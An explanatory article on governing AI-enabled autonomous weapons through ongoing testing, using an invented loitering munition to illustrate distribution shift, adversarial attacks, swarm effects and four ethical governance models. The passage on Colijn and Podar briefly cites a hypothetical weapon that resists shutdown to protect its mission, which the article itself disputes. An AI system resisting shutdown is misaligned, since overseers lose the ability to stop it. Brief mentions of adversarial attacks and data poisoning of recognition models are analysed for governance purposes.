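# Ongoing Testing and Evaluation as a Way to Govern Autonomous Weapons

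## What are autonomous weapons, and why is their behaviour hard to predict?

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that can choose targets and attack them on its own after someone has switched it on, with no further action from an operator. Some are loitering munitions, small aircraft that carry a built-in warhead, circle over an area and dive onto a target. Others are automatic guns that protect warships from missiles. In each case, people decide where and when to switch the weapon on, and its sensors and software then determine which object it strikes. If that software relies on artificial intelligence (AI), the weapon can behave in ways that neither its designers nor its users foresaw.

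One proposed answer is test and evaluation, which means running a system under chosen conditions and judging the results against what the system has to do. Under this proposal, a military tests a weapon before use, keeps testing it while it is in service, and restricts or withdraws it when the results are poor. Most of the public detail comes from the United States. Other states may have comparable rules, but outsiders know little about how they apply them.

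### Types of weapon

The definition above comes from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US policy also known as Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days to update the directive. The definitions below come from the 2023 version.

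A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may still find candidates, rank them, or steer itself onto the chosen target. The American Switchblade 600 loitering munition is an example. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), a human pilot did most of the flying in earlier versions and gave up control only for the final dive, when the munition could keep chasing the selected target even if the data link failed.

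The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, detects, attacks and destroys enemy radar emitters on its own, so it arguably meets the American definition of an autonomous weapon.

An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon designed so that operators can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. One example is the close-in weapon system, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles as they approach a ship. The crew watches and can cease fire, but the gun fires without needing their approval. Conroy (2024), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, cites this system as proof that such weapons can be highly reliable within a narrow range of lawful behaviour.

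A weapon's type depends on how it is operated as well as on its hardware. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", which would make them operator-supervised. But its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each target, so the company's customers seem to use them as semi-autonomous weapons. How a weapon was operated in a real strike can also be disputed. A 2021 United Nations report on the war in Libya led some analysts to conclude that the Turkish Kargu-2 drone had attacked retreating forces autonomously, which its manufacturer denies.

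Ukrainian intelligence has called the Russian V2U, a loitering munition, autonomous. *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, calls it "fully autonomous" but also says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy. Both statements can be true only if "end-to-end" requires more than the directive does, for example, that the drone plans its own route and chooses its own method of attack. Narrower functions, such as automatic target recognition, are already routine in Ukraine.

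### An example munition

The example munition is an invented loitering munition that searches a set area for armoured vehicles and attacks without further approval. Before launch, an operator enters an 8-by-5-kilometre rectangle on the map, a 30-minute time limit and the target class "armoured vehicle". Nobody can recall the munition after activation. It flies to the rectangle by satellite navigation and sweeps the ground with a camera. Several times a second, software picks out parts of the picture that might show a vehicle, and a trained model scores each between 0 and 1 for how strongly it resembles an armoured one. When an object scores 0.90 or more, the munition follows it for three seconds and keeps scoring it. If the score stays at 0.90 or above and the navigation system places the object inside the rectangle, the munition dives and detonates. If 30 minutes pass without a target, it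 crashes with its warhead unarmed.

Under the directive this weapon is autonomous, because its operator chose a class of objects rather than a "specific target group". Such a group has to be something like one particular formation of enemy tanks; a general class, or even a particular model of tank, does not qualify. Just Security describes a case where this distinction is hard to apply. Reconnaissance spots a formation of tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones at it, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for single tanks in the area, it is uncertain whether any operator can still claim to have selected those tanks.

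### How a trained model recognises a target

To a computer, a picture is a list of numbers, one or more for each pixel. The model multiplies and adds these numbers in many successive layers, using millions of further numbers called weights, and ends with a score. In symbols, the score is f(x; w), where x is the picture and w stands for all the weights. Nobody chooses the weights by hand. Developers collect N pictures, label each one "armoured vehicle" or "other", and let a program adjust the weights step by step so as to shrink the average error

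(1/N) × Σ error(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

where yᵢ is the correct label for picture i. Training stops when the error is small, preferably also on labelled pictures that the developers have held back.

The resulting code contains instructions for multiplying and adding, with no reference to turrets or tracks, and it would look much the same if the model recognised cats. An engineer cannot tell from reading it whether a tractor under a tarpaulin will score 0.20 or 0.95, because the score depends on all the weights together. The engineer has to test the model on such a tractor to find out. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, draws a similar contrast with newer AI agents, describing older autonomous systems as relatively predictable because they followed a known set of rules.

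Testing is therefore the main way to learn what the model does, but it covers only the behaviours that testers thought to check. As Colijn and Podar (2025) write in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, "we cannot measure what we do not know to measure". They conclude that nobody can reliably control such weapons, but their evidence is weaker than this conclusion requires. Their battlefield scenarios are hypothetical, and some, such as a weapon that resists shutdown to protect its mission, assume far more general abilities than an image classifier has.

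In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues take the more measured view that predictability is a matter of degree, and that a machine's hardware and software limit what it can do. The example munition may strike the wrong vehicle, but it cannot fly longer than its battery lasts or do more damage than its one warhead allows.

### Sources of unpredictability

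#### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers used to train or test a model and the data it processes in use. It can do harm even when the model performs as well as before. Suppose the developers of the example munition test it on 500 pictures of armoured vehicles and 500 of other vehicles. The model flags 475 of the armoured vehicles (95 per cent) and 5 of the others (1 per cent), so about one flagged vehicle in a hundred is a mistake.

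Now the munition searches a farming district with 10 armoured vehicles and 500 tractors, lorries and buses. Only the mix of traffic has changed. At the same rates, the munition would flag 9.5 armoured vehicles and 5 civilian ones on average, so about a third of its flags would be wrong. An attack on one of those 5 would be an unintended engagement, which is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack.

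Usually the error rates change as well. If every armoured vehicle in the training pictures stood on bare ground, the model may have learned to rely on the bare ground, and so may miss vehicles in snow. This is overfitting, where a model learns accidental features of its training data. Colijn and Podar point out that the gap between training data and battlefield conditions tends to widen as a war goes on, because surroundings and details such as uniforms change while the model does not. UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, traces unpredictable and potentially unlawful outcomes to poor, scarce or biased data. This problem is hard to solve for weapons because developers cannot collect data from future battlefields, whereas carmakers can film ordinary roads for years.

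#### An enemy who adapts

An enemy deliberately looks for a model's weak points. After losing a few vehicles to the example munition, an opposing army might hang nets over the rest, build plywood decoys to use up munitions, or jam satellite navigation. It might also find a painted pattern that lowers the model's score for a real tank from 0.97 to 0.40, even though a person would still plainly see a tank. Researchers call this an adversarial attack. Blanchard and colleagues list adversarial attacks among the hazards of these weapons, along with data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the training data.

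The directive lists jamming, spoofing and decoys alongside coding errors as causes of "failure", and requires tests against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". But testers can try only the countermeasures they know of. A month of good results also gives the enemy a month to study the weapon, so past performance is a weaker guide here than it would be for something like a bridge.

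#### Interaction between components or between weapons

A weapon can do something nobody wanted even when every part meets its specification. For example, jamming might shift the example munition's estimate of its position by 600 metres. The camera would still work, the model would still correctly recognise a tank, and the software would still correctly check the tank's estimated coordinates against the approved rectangle. But because those coordinates are wrong, the munition could attack a tank outside the rectangle, perhaps beside a school that the operator had drawn the rectangle to avoid.

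Weapons in a group can also behave in ways they would not alone. Two example munitions might share their scores by radio, each treating the other's score as independent evidence. Both look at the same tractor and score it 0.70, which corresponds to odds of 0.7 to 0.3, or 2.33. The first munition sends its score to the second, which multiplies the two odds to get 5.44 and raises its own score to 0.84. The second sends this new score back, and the first multiplies the odds by its own 2.33 again, which gives odds of 12.7 and a score of 0.93. That exceeds the threshold for attack, although neither munition has collected any new data and neither would have attacked the tractor alone.

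Imani and Lan, in *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy*, argue that safe behaviour in groups of autonomous weapons depends on the integrity of the links that coordinate them, and that adversaries are using AI too. Blanchard and colleagues add that one malfunction can set off a chain of others and lead to several unintended engagements in a row.

#### Software updates and learning

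An update can repair one fault and introduce another. If developers retrain the example munition to recognise targets under camouflage nets, the training program adjusts weights that also affect every other kind of picture, and lorries with tarpaulins may start to score above 0.90. Engineers can often trace which functions are affected by a change to conventional software, but this is much harder with a retrained model.

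Some systems also learn during use. The example munition does not, but if it did, the model used in an attack would differ from the one that passed the tests. In 2024, American, Chinese, Indian and European experts agreed on a set of practices for testing military AI. The Center for a New American Security's summary, *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), gives frequent updates and learning after deployment as reasons to test such systems throughout their lives. Agreement across those countries is notable, although the participants were academics and former officials who could not bind any government.

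#### Operators who misunderstand the system

The operator of an autonomous weapon makes few decisions, and makes them early, so a wrong belief about the weapon leads to mistakes before launch. Even when the example munition works as designed, its operator may misunderstand it. The operator may not realise that a score of 0.90 does not guarantee that nine attacks in ten will be correct, as the farming district showed, or may not know that the developers labelled armoured ambulances as armoured vehicles.

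Operators may also trust a machine too readily. *Automation bias* is the habit of accepting a computer's output over one's own evidence, and *automation complacency* is paying less attention because a system usually works. *Ethical analysis of AI-based systems for military use* discusses both as problems for people who use AI to inform decisions. They also matter for operator-supervised weapons, where the safeguard is a person who has seen the system get it right hundreds of times and has only seconds to notice that it is now wrong. The American Patriot air-defence system demonstrated this danger in 2003. The directive treats human error and faulty human-machine interaction as causes of failure, so a test without ordinary users leaves out part of the system.

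### Reliable, predictable, understandable

Debates about these weapons often run together three qualities that can come apart.

The White House memorandum defines reliability as "the ability of a system to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". Reliability therefore depends on the conditions of use. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* goes further and argues that one should ask only whether a system is reliable for a given task and user. The example munition might be reliable for a trained crew over open desert but unreliable for the same crew over farmland.

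Predictability concerns whether people can say in advance what the system will do. A munition that always ignores vehicles under nets is predictable, even though it is useless against an enemy that uses nets. Understandability concerns whether people can say why the system does what it does. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, treats the two as separate demands: that AI do what people expect, and that it do so for reasons people can understand. After ten thousand trials, a crew may predict the example munition's choices very well without knowing which features of the picture produce them. Without the reasons, nobody can tell which change in conditions will make those predictions fail. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) raises a related legal question: whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome.

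There is no agreement on how predictable an autonomous weapon must be. The International Committee of the Red Cross has called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, but Blanchard and colleagues reply that predictability is a matter of degree, with no obvious place to draw the line. They would also consider how much harm a weapon could do, so an unpredictable but nearly harmless device might be allowed. Conroy doubts that focusing on predictability will prevent the worst outcomes, because she thinks some of the most shocking recent harms came from AI that did exactly what people asked of it.

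Daniel Trusilo, a researcher at the University of St. Gallen, discusses emergent behaviour in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*. Such behaviour arises from the interactions between a system's parts and is hard to foresee by studying the parts themselves, as when ants build a nest. In a swarm of drones, Trusilo argues, emergent behaviour can make each drone less predictable while making the swarm as a whole more reliable and robust. Drones that adjust to one another can cover for losses, and a defender who cannot guess their next move will find them harder to stop. Critics who call swarms unpredictable and supporters who call them reliable may both be right, because the critics are looking at individual drones and the supporters at the whole swarm. In *The Interconnectedness of AI Systems* (2025), Finabel, a European centre for cooperation between armies, likewise expects emergent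 behaviour to bring both better operations and unintended consequences.

The argument is sound, but it is conceptual and rests on no measurements of real swarms. It also assumes that the drones fail independently. If three munitions each miss a tank with probability 0.2, and the misses are independent, all three miss with probability 0.2³, or 0.008. If they all miss together because they run the same model and a camouflage net deceives it, the probability is still 0.2. A swarm also counts as reliable if it achieves its objective, even if it destroys a bus along with the tank column. Testing meant to prevent unintended engagements should therefore still focus on how the individual drone behaves.

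### Kinds of test

The words for different kinds of test describe different questions, and one trial can serve several of them.

| Term | Meaning | On the example munition |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checks that developers built the system to its specification | Does it ever attack with a score below 0.90? |
| Validation | Checks that the system does what its users need | Does a threshold of 0.90 protect civilian traffic well enough? |
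| Developmental test | Finds and fixes faults while engineers are still building the system | Engineers fly it over parked tanks and tractors in rain and fog |
| Operational test | Judges fitness for use, with ordinary military users under realistic conditions | A regular unit launches it against an opposing force that uses decoys and jamming |
| Regression test | Repeats earlier tests after a change, to check that nothing which worked has broken | Engineers rerun all the old pictures and flights on the retrained model |

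The directive requires verification, validation, developmental tests and operational tests for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It also requires an analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", which is difficult to carry out. For weapons that use AI, testers must also confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the system on new data. This requirement implies that some faults will be discovered only after the weapon has entered service.

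### Four ways in which tests can govern a weapon

Test results restrain people only when a rule attaches consequences to them. The first way to do this is to make test results a condition of fielding a weapon, which means making it available for operational use. Officials compare the results with a standard and can refuse approval. The directive gives three senior officials this power over many autonomous weapons. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", so a weapon does not have to be perfect to be approved. Deciding what level is acceptable requires a judgement that tests cannot provide.

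Test results can also set limits on use. A weapon's operating envelope is the set of places, times, targets and conditions for which it has passed its tests and been approved. If the example munition did well over desert and badly over farmland, commanders may use it only over desert. The directive instructs commanders to use these weapons consistently with their testing. The department's ethical principles for AI call for each system to have explicit, well-defined uses and to be tested within those uses throughout its life.

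The third use of tests is to trigger a weapon's withdrawal. Testing and monitoring continue after fielding, and a bad enough result takes the weapon out of service or returns it to an earlier version of its software. The international experts whose work CNAS summarised want test plans to set out how evaluators will check that a deployed system still meets its goals. This is the least developed of the four uses in American policy. The directive requires monitoring, further tests when the design or the surroundings change, and an ability to deactivate systems that misbehave, but it does not specify what result would require a fielded weapon to be withdrawn.

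Finally, tests leave a record that can be used to hold people accountable. If the example munition hits a bus, investigators can look up whether anyone had tested it among buses, what the results were, and who approved it for that district despite them. They can also distinguish a commander who stayed inside the operating envelope from one who ignored it, and a manufacturer who reported a weakness from one who hid it. This works only if the records are complete and investigators have access to them. The department's principles call for auditable methods, data sources and documentation, but the directive commits the department only to internal audits, not to a public account.

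## What do ethical governance models ask of testing?

Testers can measure how often the example munition mistakes a tractor for a tank, but somebody still has to decide whether that rate is low enough, and people disagree about who that should be. Four models of ethical governance are meant to settle these questions. They come from just war philosophy, risk science, a dialogue between military experts, and the law on end-of-life medical care.

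### Just preparation for war

The just war tradition has long dealt with when a state may go to war and how it may fight. A newer branch, *jus ante bellum*, deals with how a state may prepare for war. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* (Regan and Davidovic, 2023) applies it to weapons that use AI anywhere in the targeting process, including software that only advises a human.

Their argument starts from the premise that a state may keep an army because an army can protect people from violent attacks on their rights. The state may therefore invest in AI weapons too, but it must prepare in ways that limit the risk of starting an unjust war or fighting unjustly. AI weapons raise both risks. They tend to fail outside the conditions their designers had in mind, and operators may not notice. During a crisis, a rival government could mistake such a failure for a deliberate attack.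 Rigorous testing reduces these risks, so a state must not deploy the weapons without it. On this view, an army that fields the example munition without testing it does wrong even if every munition happens to hit a tank.

The argument shows that testing is necessary, but not how much is enough. Regan and Davidovic concede that testers can cover only a fraction of the conditions a weapon will meet. They write that armies may have to accept some risk of failure and aim for weapons that fail "gracefully", without doing harm. The example munition fails gracefully when it runs out of time and crashes with its warhead unarmed, but not when it mistakes a bus for a troop carrier.

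Because evidence will be limited before deployment, ethical governance models call for testing throughout a weapon's life and for fielding in stages, much as hospitals gradually give junior doctors riskier tasks. Davidovic and Regan also discuss "shadow testing" in *AI-Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War*, in which a weapon records what it would attack but cannot attack it. The example munition might fly shadow missions over farmland for a month while analysts compare the targets it recorded with what was on the ground.

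#### Is there a human baseline?

Regan and Davidovic also want testers to compare an AI weapon with the alternatives, including a human doing the same job. Testers would need a measured error rate for the human to know whether the weapon does better, and neither of Regan and Davidovic's texts gives one.

Testers could get a rough baseline by running human crews through the same trials, although crews on a test range are neither exhausted nor under fire. Whether crews or the munition did better would also depend on the measure. Suppose a crew watches the farming district through a drone's camera, correctly picks out 6 of the 10 armoured vehicles and wrongly picks 4 of the 500 civilian ones. The example munition would flag, on average, 9.5 of the armoured vehicles and 5 of the civilian ones. The crew endangers fewer civilian vehicles, but 40 per cent of its choices are wrong, against 34 per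 cent for the munition. Testers would have to choose the measure for comparing them before the trials.

It may be better to compare an autonomous weapon with the commander's real alternatives than with a soldier. Those could be a slower weapon, or waiting until the tanks leave the farmland. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), argues that the legal duty to take precautions may oblige a commander to choose another weapon if a feasible one would reduce harm to civilians. So there is a legal reason, as well as a moral one, to test the alternatives.

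#### Other states' fears

The second requirement of just preparation concerns rivals. A government that fears another state's AI weapons may rush its own into service without testing them. Outsiders can count missiles but cannot see the software inside them, so they may assume the worst. Regan and Davidovic propose that states stop boasting of decisive advantages and publish how they test, without revealing the technical details of particular systems.

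They call such public commitments a "costly signal", which is doubtful because a government risks little by promising to test unless others can find out that it broke the promise. That is hard to find out because software is invisible. Letting outsiders observe a system in operation, as they later suggest, would reassure a rival more, but states would also have to give away more.

### Unpredictability as a risk

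Because no weapon is perfectly predictable, Blanchard and colleagues think regulators should ask how much risk the unpredictability creates, and then whether the people concerned are willing to bear it. They adapt a method from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in which four factors determine a risk.

| Factor | Meaning | Example munition over the farming district |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | What could do harm | A model that flags 1 per cent of civilian vehicles, a warhead, 30 minutes of flight without recall |
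| Exposure | Who and what is within reach | 500 civilian vehicles, the people in and near them, any friendly troops |
| Vulnerability | What makes them easy to harm | Nobody has warned the farmers, and they cannot leave at harvest time |
| Response | What limits the harm | The approved rectangle, the time limit, the unarmed crash, audits and liability rules |

The factors interact. Jamming, for example, is a hazard that also weakens the response, because the munition may then leave the approved rectangle.

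Assessors then combine the likelihood of harm with its severity. About a third of the vehicles that the munition flags in the farming district are civilian, and it attacks only once, so a launch has about a one-in-three chance of destroying a civilian vehicle. Blanchard and colleagues illustrate their method with a matrix of five levels of severity and five bands of likelihood. If assessors rate the destruction of a full bus as "major" harm, the risk is "high", because a third falls in the band between 0.20 and 0.40. Over a stretch of desert with 10 armoured vehicles and only 20 civilian ones, the munition would flag an average of 9.5 armoured vehicles and 0.2 civilian ones. The chance of destroying a civilian vehicle would fall to about 2 per cent, and the risk rating would fall to "low".

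Following the risk scientist Terje Aven, Blanchard and colleagues would also adjust for the quality of the evidence. A likelihood based on weak knowledge could be treated as if it were one band higher. If the desert figure came only from simulations, its rating would rise from "low" to "high". Field trials in the desert could bring the rating back down by strengthening the evidence, without any change to the munition.

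If the munition gets a high rating, the army could add a recall link, shorten the flight time, redraw the rectangle to avoid roads, or stop using the munition over farmland altogether, and then rate it again.

The matrix is crude. It rates "serious" harm as "negligible" whenever the likelihood is below 0.20, so a one-in-six chance of a serious accident would count as negligible. It also does not specify whether the likelihood is for one launch or many. The chance of a wrong strike is 2 per cent for one desert launch, but the chance of at least one across a hundred launches is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent, which raises the rating from "low" to "extreme". Blanchard and colleagues present the matrix as a starting point and suggest replacing its bands with continuous scales, which would fix the first problem but would still not specify how many launches the likelihood covers.

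#### Who accepts the risk?

The final step measures what the authors call risk appetite, meaning how much risk a community will take in pursuit of its aims. They borrow a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

W = (I × w₁) / (C × w₂)

In the formula, I is how badly the weapon interferes with a principle, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from soldiers, and C is how much the military aim matters in the particular case. The weights w₁ and w₂ are the general importance of the principle and of the aim. A high W favours protecting the principle. Blanchard and colleagues decline to assign numbers because people could see them as arbitrary, but an invented case shows how the formula works. With equal weights, an interference of 4 over farmland and a military importance of 2 give W = 2, which counts against the launch. If the tanks are about to overrun a town, somebody may raise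 the importance to 16. W then drops to 0.25, and the same munition becomes tolerable though its error rate has not improved.

A formula that lets a large enough military gain offset poor target recognition also blurs a legal distinction. The law of war forbids directing attacks at civilians whatever the gain, and it weighs gain only against incidental harm.

#### Is every threshold arbitrary?

Any threshold raises the question of why a munition should attack at a score of 0.90 and not at 0.89. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that two regulators could rate the same weapon differently, and that developers who thought the ratings arbitrary might stop respecting them. They propose stating openly what evidence each rating is based on, and letting a legitimate forum of militaries, civilians and humanitarian organisations set the limits.

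A stronger reply is that a threshold expresses a value judgement, which people can work out and dispute. Let B be the benefit of destroying an armoured vehicle, H the harm of destroying a civilian one, and p the probability that a flagged vehicle is armoured. On average, attacking does more good than harm if

p × B > (1 − p) × H, which is the same as p / (1 − p) > H / B

In the farming district, p is about 0.66, so the left side is about 1.9. An army that justifies a launch there in this way treats destroying a civilian vehicle as less than twice as bad as destroying an enemy tank is good. Over the desert, the figure is nearly 50. The exact line is still a convention, like a speed limit, but 1.9 and 50 are far enough apart for people to debate the difference.

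The forum is the weaker part of the answer because it does not exist, and Blanchard and colleagues admit that a global community is hard to define for this purpose. A retired American officer, writing in Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024), proposed a similar scheme that centers on testing and has five tiers of risk. Such schemes can sort weapons into tiers, but somebody must still have the authority to decide which tiers are acceptable.

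### Practices for a weapon's whole life

*AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (test, evaluation, verification and validation), which CNAS has summarised, came out of nearly two years of unofficial talks among international experts looking for practices that all of them could accept. It offers no theory of justice or of risk. It comes closest to a premise in its last item, the precautionary principle, which says that until states have more experience with military AI, they should treat systems whose effects are unknown with "caution, pause, and review".

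The experts want each weapon tested before deployment, after it, and again before each move to a different operational environment, until the weapon is retired. An army that had approved the example munition for use in the desert would have to test it again before the first launch over farmland. Test plans should identify catastrophic errors in advance, along with ways to prevent and detect them, and should use "red teams", people whose job is to attack the system's design and assumptions. For high-risk weapons, testing should also cover how to return the system to an earlier version of its software or a safe mode. The results should reach the commanders who deploy the weapon and the civilian leaders above them.

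The practices give more detail than the other three models on how to respond to bad results. If a deployed system misses its performance goals, its users should take "appropriate corrective actions". Governments should also consider standards for investigating serious incidents. These standards would specify which incidents count, whether outsiders may investigate, how to protect secret information and how much to publish.

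The practices set no minimum standard of performance. Each state chooses its own performance goals, so a state could set a lenient goal for the example munition, meet it, and fully comply. Leaving out a minimum may have been necessary to reach an agreement that included Chinese and American experts.

The experts also say that human commanders and operators must remain responsible for targeting decisions, and that testers should find out how well operators can supervise a system. Nobody can supervise or recall the example munition after launch, so if a human is responsible for what it strikes, that responsibility has to come from something the person did earlier.

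### Limits that commanders set in advance

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes that people do that earlier act, deliberation, before the weapon leaves. People cannot deliberate at machine speed, follow hundreds of machines at once, or stay alert for weeks while a submarine drone does almost nothing. Yet they are responsible for an outcome only if they decided freely, knew enough about the situation and were capable of acting on their decision.

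An *advance control directive* would record what an autonomous weapon may do while nobody can intervene. It is inspired by the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would refuse if they later lost the ability to decide. Before signing the directive, a commander works through scenarios in simulation with lawyers, engineers and operational experts, slowing down fast engagements and speeding up slow ones so that people can follow them. Devitt suggests that the document describe the weapon, the conditions and missions covered, and the legal obligations. Devitt also suggests including the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for what, safety procedures, the recovery of damaged weapons, and the logs to keep for later review.

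For the example munition, a directive might authorise daytime launches over one desert sector but forbid them within two kilometres of a main road or after any report of jamming. The manufacturer might be accountable for the recognition model within those limits, and the commander for any launch outside them.

Testing matters here because moral responsibility requires knowledge. Devitt argues that a commander who saw only part of the evidence cannot carry full moral responsibility, just as a patient who signs after receiving misleading information has not really consented. The person who signs therefore has to see unfavourable test results and understand what the numbers mean. In one of Devitt's examples, a sensor reports 95 per cent confidence that it sees an enemy truck, but the enemy has put out cardboard cut-outs of wheels.

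Devitt acknowledges the best argument against the proposal, which also comes from medicine. After some forty years, there is a wealth of evidence that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because clinical conditions change quickly and the conversations beforehand cannot cover them all. Devitt replies that engineers can restrict a machine's functions, and that a machine, unlike a patient, will not change its mind. This reply is only partial, because it does not address situations that nobody imagined when signing, and in war an enemy works hard to create them. The approach looks more promising for Devitt's less controversial cases, such as a torpedo sent to disable a ship, than for a search over farmland.

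### Where the models differ

| | Just preparation | Risk-based | Model practices | Control directives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as good enough | Trust that matches real performance, and a comparison with alternatives | A risk that the community will tolerate | Meeting the performance goals in the test plan | Lawful limits that a commander will answer for |
| Who decides | The state that deploys the weapon | A forum that includes civilians and humanitarian groups | Commanders and civilian leaders | The commander who signs, under national rules |
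| When to test again | After changes that the rules list in advance | For each new configuration or context | Before each new environment and after updates | When preparing the next directive, with lessons from the last operation |
| After a bad result | Retrain operators, restrict, use a human instead, or abandon the algorithm | Add safeguards, restrict or prohibit | Correct, return to a safe version, investigate | Review the launch against the directive, hold people responsible, revise |

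The models differ most on who decides. Only the risk-based model gives a say to people like the farmers under the munition's flight path, but it depends on a forum that nobody has set up. The others are easier to adopt because they rely on offices that armies already have, but they leave the judgement to the side that wants the weapon.

Davidovic and Regan have the most practical idea for retesting, which they call "modular" testing. Clear rules would set out which tests each kind of change requires. A new battery might require only new flight tests, a retrained model would have to be tested again on all the pictures, and a new region would require field trials. The rules should also define when a weapon has changed so much that it counts as a new one and needs the whole programme again, but Davidovic and Regan do not say where that point lies. Davidovic now co-leads PRIO's *Ethical Risk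 Management for AI-Enabled Weapons*, a project that aims to give defence officials usable methods for assessing risk by 2028.

None of the models includes a rule for which results would force a weapon out of service, and American policy lacks one too. The models could work together, however. A forum could set the tolerable risk, test plans could express it as performance goals, and each commander could learn from directives where those goals hold.

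### Could testing clear a weapon of being "unpredictable"?

All four models allow that some autonomous weapons will pass. Since 2021, the ICRC has called for bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* applies the first ban to weapons whose effects people cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain. This ban rests on the law of war, which already prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. A user who cannot tell what a weapon will do can neither direct it nor limit its effects in these ways, and the ICRC likens using such a weapon to "blind firing".

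Testing could help to show that the example munition falls outside the ban. In its position paper, the ICRC asks that users be able to predict a weapon's effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty", including the risk of error. If desert trials showed that about 2 per cent of launches would hit a civilian vehicle, a commander would have such a prediction. The ban also covers weapons that are unpredictable because of how and where people use them, so the same munition could be permissible over desert and prohibited over farmland. Tests would help to determine where its use is allowed.

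Explanation is harder to test, because trials may not reveal why the munition chooses as it does. The ICRC's wording is inconsistent on whether that matters. One version bans weapons that do not allow a user to "understand, predict and explain" them, so a weapon that fails on any one count seems to be banned. Another refers to weapons that people cannot understand, predict "or" explain, which, read literally, covers only those that fail on all three. Good test results alone might make the munition acceptable under the second wording, but could not under the first.

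The ICRC also names weapons that incorporate machine learning as likely examples of unpredictable weapons. Its argument is most convincing for a model that keeps learning after launch, which the example munition's model does not do. The ICRC doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of complex swarms from probabilities. If that doubt extended to single munitions, no test could resolve it, because tests of such systems provide probabilities. But the ICRC does not seem to go that far. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports draft treaty language that would require tests in realistic and variable environments and "adequately" predictable target selection.

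The terms "adequately", "sufficiently" and "reasonable" all require a threshold. Holland Michel asked in 2020 what level of predictability is appropriate for a given use and how anyone could assure it, and the ICRC's position still gives no figure. A weapon therefore probably needs testing to avoid the ban, but whether testing is enough depends on a judgement like the one Blanchard and colleagues want a forum to make.

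The ICRC's proposals would place further limits even on a predictable weapon. Tanks are acceptable targets because they are military objects by nature and remain so between launch and strike. Civilians must be absent, so the weapon could not be used in the farming district, however low its error rate. Where feasible, a human must be able to supervise and deactivate the weapon. Otherwise, it must be able to destroy or neutralise itself, and the munition might meet that condition by crashing unarmed. Any change that affects how the weapon selects targets, such as retraining, would require a new legal review.

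### Does testing make these weapons respectable?

One worry is that certificates and test reports will lend legitimacy to weapons that states ought to ban. The ICRC insists that legal reviews are no substitute for agreed international limits. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, is wary of evaluation based on "realistic simulations", which a state could pass without testing the weapon in real conditions.

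Both sides can cite the history of landmines. States restricted mines in 1980, and in 1996 they added requirements such as fencing, monitoring and limits on how long a mine stays active. In 1997 a large majority of states concluded that careful use was not enough and banned anti-personnel mines. The rules on use did not prevent a ban, but it came 17 years after the first restrictions. The ICRC thinks prohibitions have worked best when states adopted them before a weapon reached the battlefield, as with blinding lasers.

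Supporters of testing can reply that tests also give grounds for rejecting a weapon, and that demands for testing and prohibition are compatible. The ICRC backs testing duties and prohibitions in the same document, and Stop Killer Robots wants treaty language on predictability and reliability. The worry applies most to a model that includes no way to reject a weapon. Regan and Davidovic allow that bad results may mean abandoning an algorithm, and the risk-based model includes prohibition. The model practices call for caution and correction but do not describe any weapon that a state should refuse outright.

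### Dignity

A different objection would stand even if the munition never made a mistake. A paper for the Red Cross Red Crescent Conference (2022) states the concern that sensors and software would replace human decisions about whether other people live or die. L'Osservatorio's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* says humanitarian agencies fear the loss of human agency, human dignity and moral responsibility. In a joint appeal reported in Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), the United Nations and the ICRC called the autonomous targeting of humans a moral line that nobody should cross. On this view, a person who dies because a sensor reading matched a profile has died without anyone considering them or having the chance to spare them.

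One reply is that a human does decide. The ICRC itself says that the decision to launch is always human, and a directive of the kind Devitt proposes would make that decision a careful one. But the human chooses an area and a class of target, not a particular person. Artillery also kills people no gunner has seen, though, and few think this alone makes it impermissible. Another reply is that if a well-tested weapon killed fewer bystanders than the alternatives, refusing it for the sake of the targets' dignity would lead to more bystander deaths. Nobody has yet supplied the human baseline needed to tell whether such a weapon would kill fewer.

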